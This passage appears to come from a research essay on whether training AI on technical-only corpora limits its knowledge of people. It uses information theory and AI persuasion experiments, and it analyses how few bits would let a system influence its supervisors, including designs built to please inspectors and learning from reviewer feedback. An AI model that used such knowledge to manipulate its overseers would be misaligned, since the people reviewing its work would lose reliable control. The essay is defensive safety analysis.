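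Filtering worked better on rules of grammar. English speakers say "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore". Sindlinger and colleagues' largest model preferred the right version in 86% of such pairs, while an otherwise identical model that had seen no sentences of this kind did so in 54%, close to chance. Linguists have used the method for years, and *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls it filtered corpus training. It can require very little deletion. For *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), researchers removed only 0.067% of sentences to hide the direct evidence for one rule about words like "himself", and checked a sample by hand. Results are mixed on whether models work out such rules from other evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models did and one, using invented words, in which models didn't.

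Other models have been trained without text from whole periods of history. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that a model trained on text up to 1913 needs 1.235 bits per byte for text from before its cutoff and 1.604 for later text. The difference, 369,000 bits per megabyte, reflects changes in vocabulary and style as well as missing facts. Comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained on the later text would show how much of the difference comes from not having been trained on that text and how much from the text being harder to predict.

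All these corpora are full of human language and human affairs, so the models could use one fact about people to infer another. A model trained on a technical corpus would have far fewer such facts to work from.

### Models trained only on code

Nobody seems to have run the twin-model test on a strictly technical corpus. *Exploring Software Naturalness through Neural Language Models* (2020) came close to the right starting point by training models from scratch on C code from 100 public projects, but it tested them on C syntax, not on anything about programmers. More generally, *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how models use known facts to guess new ones.

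Researchers have made progress on filters for code. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) used a publicly available model to find passages to which it assigned low probability, and stopped the new model from learning them. In fine-tuning experiments, this reduced how often the model reproduced planted quirks of coding style from 23.6% to 1.3%, and the recovery of private values from 66.3% to 2.3%. The model did not get worse at the coding tasks they tested.

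This approach suits facts about individuals, because a model that wasn't trained on those facts assigns them low probability, but it is likely to miss facts about people in general. A ten-digit counting system or a week that starts on Monday appears in so many programs that the public model would predict it, so the filter would leave it in.

### Why a failed probe sets no upper limit

A model that fails a test may still have the knowledge it tests for. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of a dangerous subject. On multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking hid knowledge of dangerous biology slightly better than filtering did. But after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles, the models with circuit breaking quickly recovered the knowledge they seemed to have lost, while the filtered models didn't.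 If a model fails a test, developers should therefore repeat the test after fine-tuning the model on some harmless text.

The wording of the probe can matter just as much. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student model learned from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training, which identified it as ChatGPT, but in only 0.9% when the prompt identified it as Qwen. A developer who had tested only the Qwen prompt would have concluded that the preference had not transferred.

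Even if a model really lacks the knowledge, the corpus may still contain the evidence for it. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes problems that no data can settle from those where the observations are merely noisy. A single failed probe looks the same in both cases. If more data or a larger model raises the score, the evidence was in the data. If the score stays at zero, the developer still can't rule out that a better method would find some.

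### Separating what is present from what is usable

Mutual information counts everything a reasoner with unlimited computing power could get from a corpus. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, whose method for measuring a training run gave the upper limit for English, proposed a quantity called *epiplexity* for reasoners with limited computing time.

Consider all programs that can calculate the probability of any possible dataset, and produce samples of their own, within a time limit T. Each program P has a length |P|, and encoding the dataset X with its help takes a further log₂ 1/P(X) bits. Finzi and colleagues choose the program with the smallest average total:

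$$P^* = \arg\min_P \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

The length of P* is the epiplexity, which measures the structure a reasoner can learn in the time available. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures the part that still looks random.

For example, suppose a dataset is a million bits long and the time limit is a day. A 100-bit program that treats the data as coin tosses doesn't compress it, so the total is 1,000,100 bits. A 50,000-bit program that finds some patterns leaves 600,000 bits unexplained, for a total of 650,000. If no other program that runs within a day has a lower total, the epiplexity is 50,000 bits. A 20,000-bit program that leaves 500,000 bits unexplained would have a lower total, but it doesn't count if it takes a year to run.

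Encryption is the clearest example of how data can contain information that a model can't use. Finzi and colleagues proved that when a short key generates a long stream of random-looking bits, nearly all of those bits count as random for a reasoner with realistic computing limits, and the epiplexity is close to zero. A corpus that included an encrypted dictionary could therefore contain all 553,809 bits of the English word matching without the model being able to use any of them.

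They also tested this on cellular automata that consist of a single row of cells. Given the starting row, language models had to predict the row 48 steps later. With one rule, the models learned to do this almost immediately, so there was little structure to learn. With another, they made no progress. With a third, they kept improving slowly and learned far more structure, although all three rules are equally short.

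Computation can thus create structure that wasn't visible in the rule. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, started with the rules of chess and played against itself to learn strategies that take up megabytes. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because those strategies contain no new information about people. So a technical corpus can have high epiplexity and still reveal little about humanity.

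What a developer needs is the part that concerns people. If Y stands for a set of facts about them, the corpus X makes them more predictable to a limited reasoner by

$$H_T(Y) - H_T(Y \mid X)$$

where H_T is the time-bounded entropy. The twin-model test gives a rough estimate of this quantity for one kind of model.

The arrangement of the files also affects what a model infers. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Both formats contain the same information, but the second is harder to predict, and models trained on it learned more structure. With little computing power, the format made no difference. A developer who only reorders or decodes files adds no information about people, but could make the information already there easier to learn.

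How much a model can learn from a dataset depends on what it already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of data can collapse if the learner already has the program that generated it. Similarly, a model trained on web text may find little new structure in technical files, yet still use a few bits from them to choose between things it knows. For a model trained from scratch, epiplexity typically grows with computing power, so developers would have to retest the same corpus each time they train a larger model.

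## How few bits about people would be enough to influence them

A system doesn't have to reconstruct humanity to influence the people who supervise it. Someone who reviews bridge designs knows tens of thousands of words and has a lifetime of memories, but few of these affect whether they approve a particular design. The relevant threshold is therefore the smallest number of bits about people that would change a system's choices enough to affect its supervisors' choices, rather than the total for a language or a mind.

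### What a bit is worth

Decision theory measures this with the *value of information*. Suppose someone has to choose an option a, and the result u(a, V) depends on an unknown fact V. If they can first learn Z, the value of doing so is

$$\text{value of } Z = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,V)\mid Z]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,V)]$$

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning Z, and the second is the best average result without it. If Z would never change the choice, the two terms are equal and Z is worth nothing, however many bits it contains.

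Someone choosing among k options needs at most log₂ k bits of information, because that is enough to identify the best one, and knowing why it is best wouldn't improve the result.

For example, suppose a library has 16 versions of a reminder letter for overdue books. One version gets a 60% response and each of the others gets 50% (invented figures), but the librarian has no idea which is best. Choosing at random gets an average response of 50.6%. Knowing the best version takes 4 bits and raises the response to 60%, and no other information about the readers would improve the choice.

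Fewer bits can still help. A yes-or-no answer that halves the list carries 1 bit and gives the librarian a one-in-eight chance of picking the best letter, for an average response of 51.3%. Evidence that points to the best letter 49% of the time, and otherwise to any of the rest equally often, also carries only 1 bit, but it raises the average response to 54.9%, almost half of the possible gain. The tighter form of Fano's inequality is exact for this kind of evidence.

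*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) draws the same distinction for systems that learn by trial and error. Communication engineers try to transmit as many bits per second as they can. A learning system uses bits only as a means to reward, so it has to weigh what it takes to get each bit against how much that bit helps.

The 4 bits don't cover writing the letters. Without a list of versions, the librarian would have to choose among all possible letters. There are 27³⁰⁰ possible texts of 300 characters using 26 letters and a space, so choosing one takes at most 1,427 bits. That is far less than the 553,809 bits needed to match all English words to their concepts, but it provides only a single fixed message. Preparing a reply to each of 1,000 possible answers would take 1.4 million bits, more than learning English would take.

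### Identity, traits and common regularities

A system could have information about who somebody is, what that person is like, or what most people have in common. Identifying one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits (log₂ 8,000,000,000). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explains how ordinary facts add up to this. A birthday gives 8.5 bits, and living in a US postal area with 452 residents gives 23.8. Adding the person's sex brings the total to 33.3 bits, slightly more than the 32.6 needed to identify one person in the 2007 world population.

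Cook calculates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that an American's postal code, sex and date of birth together carry 29.7 bits of information, which could be enough to tell everyone in the United States apart. In practice, Latanya Sweeney found that these three facts identify 87% of Americans.

An identity, like the name of a program's author, only picks out one person from a list, so on its own it doesn't help anyone choose which letter to send that person.

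Knowing people's traits can help influence them even without knowing their names, but only if different people respond best to different things. Suppose half of the library's readers are under 40. Letter A gets a response from 60% of them and 55% of the older readers, while letter B gets 50% and 56%. A librarian who doesn't know anyone's age should send everybody letter A, which gets a 57.5% response overall. Knowing each reader's age group takes 1 bit per reader and lets the librarian send A to the younger readers and B to the older ones, which raises the response to 58%. If letter A had worked better in both groups, knowing their ages would not have raised the response at all.

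Knowledge of what works on most people takes fewer bits, because the same fact applies to everyone. Learning that letter A does better on average takes 1 bit, whether the library has 100 readers or a million. In this example, that bit improves on choosing a letter at random by 2.25 percentage points.

### What persuasion experiments found

Experiments with AI models show a similar pattern. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of one of 707 positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group.

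In some conversations, the model had personal data about the participant, including their initial rating, a written explanation of it and, in some experiments, nine more facts such as age, education and party. The data made the model 0.43 percentage points more persuasive on average, and no method of using them added more than 1 point. Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect without personal data at 8.5 points in their accepted manuscript, so the data increased it by about 5%.

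The personal data contained about 200 bits per person but added less than half a point. A rating from 0 to 100 takes up to 6.7 bits, nine facts with five possible answers each take up to 21, and a 30-word explanation takes about 180 at 6 bits a word. The five answers per fact and the 30 words are guesses.

Choosing a good general strategy increased persuasion more and required fewer bits. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation, so identifying the best one takes at most 3 bits. With that prompt, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, the model was 2.29 points more persuasive than with an instruction simply to be as persuasive as it could. Some prompts based on psychological theories of persuasion did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

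The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the first model drafted at least 12 replies and the second picked one. Picking one of 12 takes 3.6 bits, or about 25 bits over an average conversation of seven turns. Choosing replies this way added 2.32 points for open-source models but only 0.63 for commercial ones.

| Added knowledge | Bits, at most | Points gained |
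|---|---:|---:|
| One participant's rating, reasons and nine traits | About 200 per person | 0.43 |
| Which of eight strategies works best | 3 in all | 2.29 |
| Which of 12 replies works best, for open-source models | About 25 per conversation | 2.32 |

The comparison probably understates the value of personal data. Participants revealed things about themselves as they talked, so even a model that started without the data could learn some of these things.

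Other studies also found little benefit from personal data. According to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Lin and colleagues detected no gain from tailoring messages to individuals. Scientific American describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 US adults discussed the 2024 presidential election with a model, which shifted their preferences by a couple of points. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) covers trials in which one generic message worked as well as personalised messages or interactive chats, with shifts of 2.5 to 4 points. The 2025 study differed on conversation, which it found 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

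In the later study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. AI shifted participants' political attitudes by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than 19 professional canvassers.

AI's advantage was statistically significant in 45 of 49 groups of participants defined by demographics, politics and psychology. Only 2 of 14 characteristics clearly affected the size of the advantage: how much participants already agreed with the position and how much they knew about the issue. This fits the idea that much the same things persuade most people.

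In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to canvassers.

These effects faded. Among participants the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But a supervisor may decide within minutes whether to approve something, so a short-lived effect could be enough.

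The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters they had coached. Most of the bits that persuaded people were probably about the issue rather than the listener. *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science* similarly describes models that relied on relevant facts and evidence instead of sophisticated psychological techniques.

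### Models that start without human text

Every model in these experiments had already learned from vast amounts of human text. The smallest one in the 2025 study had half a billion parameters and had trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 1.8 billion bits, or 144 times the estimate for an adult's knowledge of English. The experiments measured what a little extra knowledge adds to what a model has already learned, so they don't show that 3 bits about people would be enough on their own to influence them.

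The 3 bits also depend on prior knowledge of people. They select one of eight written instructions, and a model can follow an instruction to present evidence only if it understands English and knows what people accept as evidence. Personal data may add so little because the models already know a lot about people who hold a given opinion. The same 200 bits might help a system that knew nothing about people much more, or not at all if it couldn't interpret them.

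General knowledge seems to make models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared open-source models that had all received the same conversational training, and found that ten times as much computing power in the initial training added 1.83 points to their persuasive effect. But larger models learn more about everything, so this doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing about people.

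A system trained only on technical files would also lack the language, including the several hundred thousand bits needed to match words to concepts. Even if it needed only the thousand most common words, it wouldn't have the facts about housing or immigration that the models in the experiments used.

This objection is correct for conversation. The persuasion studies can't show how few bits a system that starts from scratch would need.

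### Influence without words

A system can influence people without talking to them, because people act on technical results. An engineer given a load limit for a bridge will normally design the bridge to stay within it. If a system can return any of 1,024 designs and people build the one it returns, its choice determines 10 bits of what they build, even if it knows nothing about them.

Kumar and Garrabrant worried about designs that appeal to their inspectors more than they serve their purpose. Producing such a design deliberately requires some knowledge of the inspectors, but perhaps not much. If 16 designs are equally good by every technical measure and the inspectors prefer one, identifying that one takes at most 4 bits of information and no vocabulary for describing people. A technical corpus could supply some of this information, since standards and specifications record what engineers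 care about, such as cost and safety margins.

The finding about claims is also less reassuring for technical work than for politics. A system trained on engineering files may have learned nothing about immigration, but it could produce many claims about bridges, often as numbers and drawings. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants in the 2026 study were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Expert reviewers might do better in their own field, but the study doesn't settle this, because its participants were members of the public who talked to strangers, mostly about politics.

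### Feedback as a source of bits

When people react to a system's work, they give it information that no filter has checked. A verdict of "approved" or "rejected" carries up to 1 bit, a rating from 1 to 5 carries up to 2.3, and a choice among 16 designs carries up to 4. If P stands for the facts about people, F for the filtered corpus and R₁ to Rₙ for the reactions, the total is

$$I(P;F,R_1,\dots,R_n) = I(P;F) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(P;R_i \mid F,R_1,\dots,R_{i-1}) \le I(P;F) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(R_i)$$

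A filter can reduce only the first term, I(P;F). Even a perfect filter, which reduces that term to zero, does not remove the bits in the reactions, so the budget should include feedback as well as the corpus.

Suppose ten reviewers each judge 100 results a day for 250 days and approve 90% of them. Each verdict carries at most 0.47 bits, so the year's 250,000 verdicts carry at most about 117,000 bits. Most of that information will be about the quality of the results. If 1% of it is about the reviewers (a guess), the system receives at most about 1,200 bits about them. That is a tiny fraction of the information needed to describe a language, but it is enough to specify 300 choices among 16 options each.

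The system's behaviour also affects what it learns. Lu and colleagues give the example of a learner that has a set of coins with unknown biases and chooses which one to toss next. They treat dialogue the same way, with each message as an action and each answer as an observation.

The library's 16 letters work like the coins. Suppose the librarian knows that one version gets a 60% response rate and the others get 50%, but not which one is best. If the library sends out versions at random, each outcome (a response or none) gives about 0.0017 bits about which is best. By Fano's inequality, finding the best version with at most a 1% chance of error takes at least 2,300 outcomes. If the library chooses each version based on earlier outcomes, it could get at most 0.0073 bits per outcome, which lowers the minimum to about 530. A simple test that sends every version to the same number of people needs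 about 8,000 outcomes in total.

So learning 4 bits from reactions is slow, but a system that deals with many people could still do it, and what it learned would apply to everybody. The model that picked replies in the 2025 study had learned from 56,283 conversations. If each conversation provided one change in rating between −100 and 100 points, each change carried at most 7.7 bits, and all of them together at most about 430,000 bits. The changes probably contained far less information about what persuades people, because ratings also change for other reasons.

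Human debaters had much less feedback to learn from. In the 2026 study, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how much they had persuaded the other person in each of about 20 conversations. Those scores carry at most about 150 bits. The tool also showed them what an AI would have written in their place. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

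A system can learn from verdicts only how people react to things it has tried. If it submits bridge designs, it could learn which designs its reviewers like, but not what English words mean. Written comments are a much richer source because they pair words with a design whose properties the system already knows, much as a corpus pairs the word "sort" with a function that sorts. If each of the 250,000 verdicts came with 50 words of explanation, the system would receive 12.5 million words in a year, more than a child learning English hears in that time. These explanations would reintroduce a large amount of English even if the developer had deleted every comment from the corpus.

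None of these persuasion studies tested a system that began without human text and learned about people only from their reactions, so they don't show how fast such a system could learn. Developers can still calculate an upper limit on how much the system could know about people by recording every verdict, rating and comment it receives and adding their entropy to the bits in the corpus.
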